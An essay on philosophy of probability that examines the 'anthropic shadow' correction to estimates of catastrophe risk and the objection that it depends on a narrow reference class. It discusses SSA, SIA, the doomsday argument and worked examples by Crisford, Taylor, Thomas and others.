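# The reference-class objection to the anthropic shadow in estimates of catastrophe risk

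## The case for correcting risk estimates for our own survival

Geologists and astronomers often estimate the risk of a natural catastrophe from how often it has happened before, which they work out by counting and dating impact craters, volcanic calderas and layers of ash. But a catastrophe bad enough to have prevented human existence cannot appear in any record that humans examine, so the record may make such catastrophes look rarer than they are. Writers use the term "anthropic shadow" both for the past catastrophes that nobody could observe for this reason and for the resulting bias they suspect in risk estimates.

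The term "anthropic shadow" comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Risk Analysis*, 2010), which argued that risk analysts systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, and that the estimates need correcting. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already warned against inferring from the Earth's long survival that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers only live in places that escaped them.

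Critics who raise the reference-class objection argue that the correction works only if people reason as though they were random members of one narrow, hard-to-define group of observers. Other critics think the correction fails whichever group people choose.

### The fishing net and the missing craters

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, illustrated the underlying intuition with an example he credits to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. If the net catches fish of every size equally well, this is good evidence that the pond holds few small ones. But if the net cannot hold anything shorter than six inches, the catch would look the same whether the pond had no small fish or thousands. Bostrom uses the term "observation selection effect" for cases where the filter is the need for an observer rather than a limit of an instrument.

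Ćirković and colleagues apply this to asteroids. The body that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, was 10 to 20 kilometres across. If a 100-kilometre body had hit the Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. So the lack of such a crater, they argue, does not show that the chance of such an impact is tiny. No geological record we could observe would include an impact that large and recent, so anyone who estimates the chance of one by extrapolating from observed frequencies will get a figure that is too low.

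A recent catastrophe needs less force than an ancient one to rule out present observers, and so to fall in the anthropic shadow, because life takes tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. Two million years after the Chicxulub impact, the planet was probably still unfit for observers to evolve, but the impact did not rule out observers today. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the known craters by size and age and found almost none that were both large and young, which they offer as a possible illustration of the effect. This is weak evidence, because if large impacts are rare, a short recent period will usually contain none even without a selection effect. Ćirković and colleagues also distinguish the shadow from erosion, which removes old traces of every kind. In their view, an analyst who has fully corrected for erosion would still have to correct for the shadow.

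### The single-event model

The mathematics first appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007), and the 2010 article reuses it. It covers one stretch of the past, say a million years, and one kind of catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. P is the chance that the catastrophe happens in that stretch, and Q is the chance that observers survive it if it does. The evidence is that observers exist now.

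There are three possible histories:

- Nothing happens, with probability 1 − P, and observers exist.
- The catastrophe happens and observers come through it, with probability PQ.
- The catastrophe happens and there are no observers afterwards, with probability P(1 − Q).

Anyone who is around to ask can cross off the last of these. The two that remain have a total probability of 1 − P + PQ, and the catastrophe occurs in the PQ part. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

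Probability that the catastrophe happened, given that observers exist = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This can never exceed P, as Ćirković points out, and it is smaller than P whenever the catastrophe is neither impossible nor certain and might have been fatal. Dividing P by it gives what he calls the overconfidence parameter:

Overconfidence = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Both papers use the same example, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Of 1,000 imaginary planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and observers survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability of the event is 5.5 times the initial estimate. Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that anyone should multiply an observed frequency by 5.5.

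The same formula can be written as (1 − P)/Q + P. Deadlier events have a lower Q and therefore a larger factor. With P still at 0.5, lowering Q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor from 5.5 to 50.5, and lowering it to 0.001 raises the factor to 500.5. Rarity also increases the factor, but by less. For a catastrophe with P = 0.01 and Q = 0.1, the factor is about 9.9, and as P shrinks it approaches an upper limit of 1/Q.

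As Q approaches zero, the factor by which the historical record can understate the risk grows without limit. An event that nobody can survive is missing from the past of every inhabited planet, whether its chance was 1 in 100 or 99 in 100, so observers on a safe planet and a dangerous one would find the same clean record. The 2010 article's strongest claim is therefore that when an event is certain to kill everyone, estimates of its probability drawn from history deserve "no confidence". The article uses this claim against a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders.

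Ćirković traces the effect to a difference between past and future. A person who knew nothing about geology could expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow, but could not expect to find traces of one from yesterday, because it would have left no one to look. Estimating future risk from past frequency ignores this difference. That causes no error for events that leave observers unharmed, where Q = 1 and the factor in the formula is exactly 1.

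In the 2010 article, Ćirković and colleagues also sketch a version with N possible disasters, each with the same chance of occurring and the same chance of being lethal. If N is four and the earlier numbers still apply, each disaster has a 50% chance of occurring and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does. Observers then survive all four periods on about 9% of planets. Their records contain an average of 4/11 of a disaster, compared with the two expected from the underlying chance. Ćirković and colleagues did not derive a correction factor from this model, and the figure of 5.5 rests on the single-event case alone. They left the details to later simulations, remarking only that conditions among the survivors would be strongly biased.

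### Which hazards, and which evidence escapes

The paper calls for correcting a risk estimate only when three conditions hold. The hazard must have been able to destroy our species or its predecessors, its probability must be sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of its frequency must rest largely on records from the Earth. The paper lists four hazards that broadly fit: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (both violent stellar explosions), and extremely strong solar flares.

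The last of the three conditions matters most in practice, because astronomers can often study the cause of a catastrophe directly instead of counting its past effects. A telescope survey of near-Earth asteroids finds the dangerous ones whether or not similar asteroids have ever struck the Earth. The 2010 article acknowledges that such surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the impact hazard, though it leaves open a faint possibility that a population of large dark bodies remains undetected. For stellar explosions, astronomers can look at other galaxies like the Milky Way. For a collision with a passing star or a black hole, they can use what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood, and the article predicts no appreciable bias in that case.

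Other bodies in the solar system provide only limited evidence about impact rates. The Moon has hardly any erosion and no inhabitants whose existence could bias its crater record, but researchers cannot yet date a large set of its craters precisely, and most of the big ones date from an exceptional bombardment about four billion years ago. Comparing crater sizes across several planets and moons avoids the need for dates, but it averages over all of solar-system history, which would hide any change in the impact rate. Ćirković considered the nearby star Tau Ceti, whose debris disc may hold about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the solar system does. Any Earth-like planet there probably suffers much heavier bombardment, which hints at what is normal for planets and does not depend on anyone's survival.

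Supervolcanoes are the clearest case for a correction. The evidence about them comes from the Earth's own record, and according to one speculative hypothesis, the Toba eruption reduced the human population to around a thousand. The correction matters much less for asteroids, because the better evidence about them does not depend on that record. So even if the argument for a correction is entirely sound, its practical use is limited to hazards known mainly from the Earth's past.

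### Self-sampling, self-indication and the reference class

The single-event model uses the existence of observers now as evidence about what the past probably looked like. A person estimating a risk has the opposite problem, because they know the past but not P. They have to decide what their own existence shows about P. Philosophers use the term "self-locating evidence" for information about who, where or when one is, and they disagree about how to use such evidence.

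One rule is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom formulated in *Anthropic Bias*. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in a group called your reference class. Rocks are not in this class, since nobody could have turned out to be a rock, but its borders are otherwise unclear. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of the same book, leaves open whether it includes gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals or superintelligent computers. Where the borders lie often makes no difference to the answer, but it matters when the hypotheses being compared imply different numbers of observers, as hypotheses about deadly catastrophes do.

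The chapter also defines a rival principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, your existence is itself a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do. Bostrom rejects it, but other philosophers do not.

A small example adapted from *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) shows how the two differ. The world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100, and Jacob exists either way. He knows all this, but at first he does not know which person he is.

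Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, Jacob begins at 50% for each world. Then he learns that he is Jacob. The chance of being that particular person was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so the discovery favours the small world by ten to one and raises the probability of that world to 10/11, or about 91%.

Under SIA, before Jacob knows who he is, his existence favours the large world by ten to one because that world has ten times as many people. Learning that he is Jacob then favours the small world by the same factor, so the two shifts cancel and he ends at 50%.

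Suppose we return to SSA but use a smaller reference class. The large world consists of the same ten people as the small one plus ninety others, and for some reason the ninety do not count. Jacob's chance of being Jacob is then 1 in 10 in both worlds, so he stays at 50% throughout. The answer moved from 91% to 50% only because we changed who belongs in the class.

The best-known use of SSA is the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of Bostrom's book, presents a version in which about 60 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that on ordinary evidence the smaller total has a probability of only 5%. A birth rank of around 60 billion is a thousand times likelier for a random member of the smaller group than for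 a random member of the larger one, and taking it into account raises the 5% to about 98%. Similarly, someone who draws ball number 7 from one of two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million, should bet heavily that it came from the urn with ten. The argument needs a reference class that includes all the people of the far future, and SIA cancels it just as it cancelled Jacob's shift. Bostrom regards the argument as inconclusive.

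The doomsday argument and the anthropic shadow both lead to the conclusion that extinction is likelier than it looks. The doomsday argument starts from a person's early place among all the humans who will ever live, while the anthropic shadow starts from the absence of certain disasters from the past. The 2010 article explicitly uses Bayes' theorem and the fact of "our existence as intelligent observers in the present epoch", but it does not mention SSA or specify a reference class. The closest it comes is a remark that one can picture the several-disaster model as a collection of Earth-like planets with well-defined ages, on which the density of observers varies with the hazards. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) argues that the correction works only if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and the reference class is chosen in a very specific way, two assumptions that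 the article leaves unstated. The objection therefore targets an assumption that Crisford says the argument needs, rather than a premise that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom stated.

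## The objection that the correction needs one special reference class

Toby Crisford reached this conclusion by asking what a planet's survival adds to the evidence in its historical record. *Against Anthropic Shadow* begins with an imaginary planet where catastrophes kill nobody. Each catastrophe leaves the sky blue with probability Q, and otherwise turns it green permanently. The inhabitants see a blue sky and reason much as Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom did. Because planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, they conclude that their record understates the risk and that they should raise their estimate.

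### The planet whose sky can turn green

The inhabitants are right about the average and wrong about what to do. To see why, take 1,000 planets where P is 0.5, and another 1,000 where it is 0.1. Let Q be 0.1 everywhere. On average, their histories turn out as follows:

| History | Planets with P = 0.5 | Planets with P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, blue sky | 500 | 900 |
| One catastrophe, blue sky | 50 | 10 |
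| One catastrophe, green sky | 450 | 90 |

Only 1 in 11 of the riskier planets with a blue sky has had a catastrophe, which is the same bias as in the single-event model. But suppose someone does not know which group their planet belongs to, and finds traces of one catastrophe on it. If they count every planet with one catastrophe, the odds are 500 to 100 that theirs is in the riskier group. If they count only those with blue skies, the odds are 50 to 10. Both are five to one, so once they know the planet's record, the colour of the sky does not change the odds. For a planet with no catastrophes, the odds are 500 to 900 by either count.

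Crisford proves this for any number of catastrophes, k. There are two ways to write the probability of everything the inhabitants know:

Probability of k catastrophes and a blue sky, given P
= (chance of k, given P) × Q^k
= (chance of a blue sky, given P) × (chance of k, given a blue sky and P)

In the version with Q^k, that term is the chance that the sky stays blue through all k catastrophes. Once k is known, Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it cannot affect the estimate of P. That leaves only the chance of k given P, which is what the naive estimate uses.

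The other version locates the inhabitants' mistake. The chance of k given a blue sky contains the bias they were worried about, and correcting for it pushes the estimate of P up. But a blue sky is also likelier where catastrophes are rare, which pushes the estimate down by exactly as much. The inhabitants corrected for the bias and forgot that the blue sky was itself good news. (The proof assumes that they know Q, or at least that their uncertainty about Q is unrelated to their uncertainty about P.)

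A clean record still does not show that the risk is zero. The economist Philip Trammell compares the case to rain. Someone who has never seen rain and sets its probability equal to its past frequency will get zero, which is too low. The remedy, whether or not rain kills observers, is to start from a reasonable prior estimate and lower it as the dry spell goes on.

Now suppose that the catastrophes kill everyone instead of turning the sky green. The 540 planets in the bottom row of the table become uninhabited, and the other numbers stay the same. A survivor with a clean record who reasons as before will put the chance of being on a riskier planet at 500 in 1,400, or 36%. To get a shadow, the survivor has to ignore the fact that survival was more likely on the safer planets, and consider only how common clean records are among each group's survivors. In the riskier group 91% of survivors have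 one, and in the safer group 99% do. These rates are so close that the clean record lowers the chance of being on a riskier planet only from 50% to 48%. If Q is zero, every survivor in both groups has a clean record and the chance stays at 50%, which is the "no confidence" result of the 2010 article.

So a defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why the probability of survival drops out of the calculation when the probability of a blue sky does not. Crisford considers two possible explanations.

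### Treating existence as guaranteed

Nobody can observe their own non-existence, so perhaps people should treat their existence as certain, however dangerous the past was. A common version of this idea is that humanity's survival of the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Jessica Taylor disputes this claim in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023).

Crisford tests the idea with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. By ordinary reasoning, you should now be 99.9% sure you picked the safer gun. If your existence was guaranteed, you have learned nothing and should still think the two guns are equally likely.

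Suppose you have to play again, and may keep your gun or switch. If you had learned nothing, you would not mind which you did. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 1 in 2 chance of surviving both rounds, because survival depends almost entirely on which gun they chose first. A player who plans to switch has to face the dangerous gun once, and survives both rounds about 1 time in 1,000. Anyone watching would bet on the player who keeps the gun. Crisford also gives a planetary version: if people knew that one of two planets suffered far more catastrophes than the other, it would be a bad idea to leave the one with the quiet history on the assumption that its history was no evidence of safety. Crisford thinks people who want probabilities to guide their decisions should prefer a different rule, but does not think that this refutes the original rule.

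Many physicists and philosophers think that the constants of nature had to fall within narrow ranges for life to be possible. Some take this as evidence that there are many universes and that ours is one that happened to be suitable. A further objection to the view that nobody should ever be surprised to exist is that it would defeat this inference, because a single universe would then explain our existence just as well. It would also defeat the explanation of the Earth's hospitable conditions by the large number of planets.

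The best defence of the rule came from Jonas Moss, in the comments on Crisford's post. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which takes in every planet whatever happened to it, from the view of a worm that can live only under a blue sky. The worm never has data from a planet with a green sky, so Moss argued that it should use the chance of k given a blue sky. In the single-event model, this means dividing the ordinary likelihood by 1 − P + PQ for each period that passed. This divisor is smaller when P is larger, so the division shifts belief towards higher risks. Moss also imagined someone outside the universe who receives a report on a planet from a sender who keeps drawing planets until one has a blue sky. The recipient clearly should allow for this selection.

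Crisford answered that the sender was always going to find a planet to report on, whereas if there is only one world, nothing guaranteed that anyone would be there to study it. I think this is right for a single world, and it also explains why having many planets might make a difference.

The roulette case did not persuade Moss at first, because Moss considered intuitions about probability unreliable. Moss changed position after Crisford added the second round. A player who treats survival as certain when learning about the guns, but as uncertain when choosing between them, is inconsistent. Moss also noticed that if the worm assigns zero probability to a green sky, it cannot reason about the sky turning green tomorrow. Moss withdrew the original argument but remained "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

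In a related argument from 2023, Christopher King claimed that people who use shadow reasoning would want to stop if they thought about it in advance. In one example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land on zero every time, and the forecaster dies if it lands on one. Before each flip, the forecaster states the chance of a one, and a friend gets a reward based on the forecast's accuracy, even if the forecaster dies. After seven zeros, shadow reasoning still gives a 1/4 chance of a one, while ordinary updating gives 1/258. Anyone choosing a forecasting rule before the first flip would choose ordinary updating, because it earns the friend more on average.

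King's general argument replaces death with a state in which a person still exists but cannot act, and keeps the value of every outcome the same. This replacement does not change which plan is best, but it means that nobody ever stops existing, so there is no selection effect to correct for.

The roulette player and King's forecaster both exist before the danger arrives and can plan for it. No human existed to plan for the impacts and eruptions of the distant past, and King concedes that his argument is weaker for events before a person's birth. Someone who thinks that never having existed is different from dying therefore has some grounds to resist his argument for those events. They would still have to give up the argument from the constants of nature to many universes, which does not depend on anyone having existed beforehand.

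### Many planets and a same-time reference class

The other explanation does not require treating your own existence as guaranteed. If there are enough inhabited planets, some will have survivors whether the risk is high or low, so the existence of survivors is almost no evidence about P. But you also know when in your planet's history you are living, and the chance of living then depends on the reference class.

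Crisford supposes that every planet has the same constant population while it is inhabited. The chance of finding yourself at a given point in history is then the number of planets still inhabited at that point, divided by the sum of those numbers over all the points your reference class covers. If the class covers only that one point, the two numbers are equal and the chance is 1, whatever P is. There is a shadow in this case because the probability of survival doesn't affect the chance.

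With any broader class, the number of planets still inhabited remains in the numerator and cancels the bias in the record, just as the blue sky did. The denominator separately counts against low values of P, because safer planets stay inhabited for longer and any one early point is then a smaller share of the total. This is the doomsday argument again, and Crisford describes the overall result as the naive estimate plus that argument.

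A small example shows the difference. Trammell worked out a version with one planet, and the other figures here are new, unpublished calculations. History has two periods, with one observer per planet in each. Either every planet has a 50% risk of sterilisation between the periods, or none has any risk, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. You find yourself in period 2.

| Planets and reference class | Chance of being in period 2 if the risk is 50% | Chance if the risk is zero | Resulting credence in the 50% risk |
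|---|---|---|---|
| Many planets, period 2 observers only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Many planets, all observers | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| One planet, period 2 observers only | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| One planet, all observers | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Many planets, all observers, plus ten per planet whom the risk cannot affect | 1/23 | 1/12 | 12/35, or about 0.34 |

The benchmark is 1/3, the probability you would give to a 50% chance of rain after one dry day if you had first thought the chance was equally likely to be 50% or zero. SIA also gives 1/3 in every row, because a world without the risk has, on average, twice as many people in your position as a world with it.

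The full shadow appears only in the top row, where surviving has not moved the credence at all. (In the third row, the chance of 1/2 allows for the possibility that the class is empty. Someone who treated their existence as guaranteed would put 1 there and get a shadow with a single planet.)

The 2/5 in the second row is also above the benchmark, but for a different reason. In period 1, the same reference class gives a credence of 4/7 in the 50% risk, since a larger share of all observers live in period 1 if many planets are about to die. Surviving to period 2 then halves the odds in favour of the risk from 4:3 to 2:3, just as a dry day halves the odds of rain. So survival counts in full as evidence of safety, and the excess comes from the doomsday argument.

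In the online discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this excess shrinks if the reference class contains a large population that the catastrophe does not affect. The last row of the table shows this effect with only ten such observers per planet. Finnveden also considered a universe with both risky and safe planets. If half the planets carry the 50% risk and half carry none, the safe ones have twice as many observers in period 2, so you should assign a probability of 1/3 to living on a risky planet. This holds even if your reference class contains only people in period 2.

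The shadow therefore arises only if the uncertainty is about something all planets share. The stability of empty space would qualify, since it depends on laws of physics that hold everywhere. How often supervolcanoes erupt on rocky planets in general might also qualify, but any peculiarity of the Earth's interior would not. This matters because supervolcanoes otherwise looked like the clearest case for a correction.

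"The same time" is also hard to define across planets. Crisford asks whether the class should contain observers who live 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, 3.7 billion years into the history of life there, or 100,000 years after the first observers with language. All three descriptions fit humans today, but they fit different aliens. If an impact delays the evolution of observers by 50 million years, a class based on the planet's age may exclude those observers because they arrive too late, whereas a class based on the age of language includes them, with the impact in their past. Catastrophes that delay observers without preventing them could therefore produce an anthropic shadow under one definition but not the other.

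### How much a conclusion may depend on the class

Crisford judges the shadow by a standard from Bostrom's own *Anthropic Bias*. Bostrom proposed that an anthropic argument is scientifically respectable when its conclusion stays much the same for any reference class a reasonable person might use. He compared choosing a class to choosing a prior probability, where reasonable people can differ but good evidence should bring them to similar conclusions.

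Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails this test because its very broad reference class includes people of the far future, who may think about quite different questions and perhaps have quite different kinds of minds. Anyone who excludes those people from the class can ignore the argument. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails because its class has to be extremely narrow, and that it may be worse off than the doomsday argument because nobody has defined that class outside simple models.

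Bostrom limits how narrow a class can be. *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of the book, describes two equally likely theories about the people in three rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the other, the numbers are reversed. If you have a black beard, you should favour the theory with more black beards by two to one. But if your class contains only people who cannot tell themselves apart from you, everyone in it has a black beard on both theories, and your probability for each theory stays at 50%. Bostrom rejects so narrow a class because it would also prevent us from testing theories of a very large universe against observations. He also suggests that arbitrary differences between people should not put them in separate classes.

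A same-time class need not be that narrow, and its defenders can draw some support from Bostrom, who lets people change classes as their information changes and so avoids accepting the doomsday argument. A defender of the shadow could use the same freedom to leave out everyone who lived before the catastrophe. In the example with many planets, this removes the doomsday effect that produced the 2/5, but it raises the credence to 1/2 instead of lowering it to 1/3. So a person who narrows their class to escape the doomsday argument may end up with a shadow. Even then, they can claim only that their class is permissible. Their conclusion fails Bostrom's test, which requires it to hold for people who choose other reasonable classes.

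The writer Scott Alexander was less troubled by this. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, he said that there probably are many planets, and that accepting strange things about reference classes seems to be "the price of admissions to anthropics". He agreed that the shadow is not obviously real, but thought it might be, with about as much strangeness as the other anthropic paradoxes.

The wider literature partly supports this reply. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still treats the choice of class as an unsolved problem, and notes that different choices can lead to substantially different conclusions about life elsewhere in the universe. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik objects that reference classes are arbitrary and correspond to nothing physically real. He discusses Radford Neal's method, which doesn't use them, but finds that it has problems if the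 multiverse is large enough.

Trammell suspected that the shadow was stranger than its rivals. He first replied that it would need a principle different from both SSA and SIA, one that nobody had defended and that most people would find stranger than either. Finnveden then suggested a reference class that changes with time, which he called "kind of a wild reference class". Trammell accepted that the principle might then count as a form of SSA, though with a class that nobody seemed to have argued for.

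Alexander's reply is partly fair, since every version of SSA needs a reference class and none has an agreed justification. But it gives no reason to prefer the class that produces a shadow, and anyone who multiplies a risk estimate by 5.5 needs one. People who keep the naive estimate also need to justify it. If many planets share the same unknown risk, SSA with all observers in the class gives 2/5 rather than 1/3, so they have to adopt SIA, include a large population that the risk does not affect, or find some other answer to the doomsday argument.

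## Whether any shadow remains under standard principles

Jessica Taylor once expected SSA to produce an anthropic shadow if only one world has intelligent life. When she worked through an example, she found that she had been applying SSA incorrectly and that SSA, like SIA, produces no shadow.

Her example is the Cold War. In a single world, a cold war may or may not happen. The latent risk is either high, so that a cold war would cause extinction 99% of the time, or low, so that it would do so 10% of the time. All four combinations are equally likely. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

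Suppose you live after a cold war that a high-risk world had a 1% chance of surviving and a low-risk world had a 90% chance of surviving. In either kind of surviving world, half of all the people who ever live do so after the war, so SSA gives odds of 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Worlds where everyone dies have half as many people, so SIA puts the probability of high risk at 43.6% rather than 50% before you know when you live. Once you learn that you live after the war, SIA also gives odds of 90 to 1. The two rules give the same odds because every world that is still possible has two billion people. Their results can differ only when the remaining possible worlds have different populations.

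Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a separate objection. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, so if such wars were very likely, most people would live after at least one. Anyone who believes the risk is high should therefore expect to find traces of a nuclear war in our past.

### Many planets with the same unknown risk

A commenter on Taylor's post replied that SSA does leave a shadow if many planets share the same latent risk. Taylor then considered 100 planets that each go through a cold war. If the risk is high, 99 die, and if it is low, 10 do. With everyone in the reference class, 1 in 101 people live after the war in the high-risk universe, and 90 in 190 do in the low-risk one. That makes the odds about 48 to 1 in favour of low risk, while SIA still gives 90 to 1.

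Taylor thinks the two rules differ here only in their starting points. Living after the war multiplies the odds by 48 under both, but SIA already favours the low-risk universe by 190 to 101 because that universe has more people. The commenter took the shadow to mean a higher final estimate of the risk, whatever the cause. Taylor answered that believers in the shadow claim something much stronger, that surviving a cold war is no evidence of low risk.

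The stronger claim does follow under SSA if the reference class contains only people who live after nuclear war became possible. Taylor finds this class odd, partly because its members would learn nothing from having survived the first cold war but would take surviving a second as evidence that the risk is low. If the second had the same risks, the same arithmetic would favour low risk by about 48 to 1.

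In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden found the same gap with only two planets. In the example, either both planets face a 50% risk of catastrophe after the first period, or both face a 10% risk. Each planet has one observer per period, and you are alive in period 2. Your credence in the higher risk should be 0.385 under SSA and 0.357 under SIA. With one planet, it should be 0.357 under both. Adding more planets widens the gap, but the credence under SSA never exceeds about 0.413.

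The gap comes from the other planet. Your own planet's survival favours the lower risk by 9 to 5 under either rule. But if the risk is 50%, there is an even chance that the other planet did not survive, which would leave three observers in total instead of four. Each observer is a larger share of three than of four, so SSA shifts the odds back towards the higher risk by a factor of about 1.13.

This also explains why Finnveden's two changes shrink the gap. The gap disappears if the planets' risks are independent, because your planet's risk is then no evidence about the other planet's population. Adding ten people whom the catastrophe cannot affect lowers SSA's answer to 0.364. Finnveden concluded that shadows of any significant size are not real, partly because he considers SSA unreasonable, especially with a restrictive reference class.

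### Whether the remainder is a shadow or the doomsday argument

Trammell replied that the remaining gap is the doomsday argument. He used a simpler case in which the risk is either 50% or zero, and the benchmark is again 1/3. The table compares one, two and many planets under SSA, with everyone in the reference class.

| Planets | Credence in the 50% risk in period 1 | Credence if survival only halved the odds | Actual credence in period 2 |
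|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3/5 | 3/7 | 1/3 |
| Two | 17/29, or about 0.59 | 17/41, or about 0.41 | 7/19, or about 0.37 |
| Many | 4/7 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

(Trammell's comment gives 5/8 for two planets in period 1, but the sum he sets out comes to 17/29.)

The doomsday argument gives people in period 1 a credence above 1/2, and survival then at least halves the odds in every row. With one or two planets, the credence falls further because people in period 2 have learned something about the total number of observers, which weakens the doomsday argument. With one planet, the argument has no effect in period 2, since anyone alive then knows that the total is two. With many planets, one planet's survival reveals almost nothing about the total, so the argument keeps its full effect.

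In these examples, people who follow SSA learn at least as much from survival as they would from a day without rain. Trammell did not object to calling the remainder a shadow, but he thought the original claim was that survival should change our beliefs less than the absence of other events does. Finnveden found this compelling. The two also agreed that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom had not argued for the time-dependent reference class that would probably produce a real shadow.

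Trammell's reading works less well for the hazards in the 2010 article. In all of these examples, some observers live before the danger, but no observers lived before the impacts and eruptions of the distant past. Suppose there are many planets and observers exist only in period 2. Everyone then lives in period 2 whether the risk is 50% or zero, so SSA leaves the credence at 1/2, which is the full shadow, even when the reference class includes all observers. Crisford's analysis does not show this because he gave each planet a constant population for as long as it was inhabited.

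A commenter on Taylor's post raised a similar worry about dangers that came before most observers were born. Taylor answered that her result would still hold if five billion people lived after the cold war instead of one billion. That is true for a single world, but with 100 planets the larger later population would reduce the odds from 48 to 1 to about 17 to 1. If nobody had lived before the cold war, the odds would be even.

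Finnveden's two ways of shrinking the gap still work here. The shadow also weakens if civilisations appear at very different points in their planets' histories, because a high rate of catastrophe would make late civilisations rarer. But someone who accepts SSA, and thinks that nearly all observers live on planets with the same unknown risk, cannot dismiss the shadow of prehistoric catastrophes as a small residual effect.

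### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas tries to settle the matter without choosing a reference class. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had other evidence. The fishing net seems to be a counterexample, since we learn nothing about small fish from a net that cannot hold them. But suppose the person fishing knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The net still could not have caught a small fish, yet the size of its holes is now good evidence that there are none. Thomas argues that life's long survival is likewise evidence about the risk.

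His main example is an Earth with one person in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q and knows from the geological record how often eruptions have happened. Mars has a parallel series of generations but no risk of extinction, and Jack's contemporary there, Jill, knows all about the Earth. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth. If the shadow arises because our existence depends on past luck, Jack and Jill should estimate P differently.

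Thomas argues that they should agree. Both know how eruptions work, what has happened on Earth, and that Jack and Jill exist. Each also knows "I am Jack or Jill". The main thing Jack knows that Jill does not is "I am Jack". This could change his estimate only if it were more likely for some values of P than for others. But whatever P is, their shared evidence leaves exactly two people he could be, and it is natural to give each a probability of 1/2.

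Thomas argues that Jack cannot rule out a fatal eruption from his existence alone. He also needs to know that he is on Earth, because before he had any evidence, he might have been Jill.

People who reject reference classes can still disagree about whether existence is evidence. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, also rejects them, but treats "I observe" as a precondition of inquiry that cannot favour one theory over another. This does not seem to bring the shadow back, because Burock allows an observer's particular properties to count as evidence if nothing guaranteed them, and living on Earth after many dangerous generations looks like such a property.

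Will Howard tested Thomas's claim in the online discussion of Thomas's paper. In his game, players draw balls from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. After an unknown number of rounds, they choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of extinction. Jack was in danger in every round, but Jill's earlier rounds were only practice. Howard first argued that the two should play differently, because every Jack who gets to choose has seen no red balls and will want another draw. He changed his mind after further thought and a simulation. Jacks are more likely to survive to the choice when red balls are rare, and this exactly offsets the selection effect. Ordinary updating gave Jack the best strategy in the cases Howard tried, though he had not proved that no counterexample exists.

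### Known chances and knowing who you are

Jack and Jill's agreement does not show that the naive estimate is right, since both could be wrong. Thomas therefore compares Jill with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out its bias. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but happens not to bark during these flips. The silence plays the same role as Crisford's blue sky, so Jacob can ignore it.

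Jill's case differs from Jacob's only in that eruptions affect how many people exist. To treat the cases alike, Thomas needs the premise that Jill's credence in an eruption should equal the chance of one when she knows who she is but has not yet learned what happened on Earth.

The premise comes from an earlier paper, *Doomsday and objective chance* (Thomas 2021), which adapts the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that people should usually match their credences to the chances they know. In Thomas's version, the rule applies directly when someone's evidence picks out at most one person and time in each possible world.

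Suppose there is an even chance that humanity will total 100 billion people or 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. A supporter of the doomsday argument assigns these even odds before you know who you are, so learning your birth rank then favours the smaller total by a million to one. Thomas assigns them after you learn your birth rank, so each total has a probability of 1/2 at that point. This implies that you should have been almost certain of the larger total before you knew anything about who you were. Thomas accepts this because knowing nothing about who or when you are is such a bizarre state that surprising results about it matter little.

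A defender of SSA can deny the premise and treat knowledge of who you are as information that overrides a known chance, just as seeing how a coin landed does. Jill's and Jack's estimates of the risk may then both be higher than the naive one. Finnveden pointed out that they would still agree under SSA, as long as they used the same reference class and it did not treat them differently. So the Jack and Jill argument does not by itself remove the doomsday effect.

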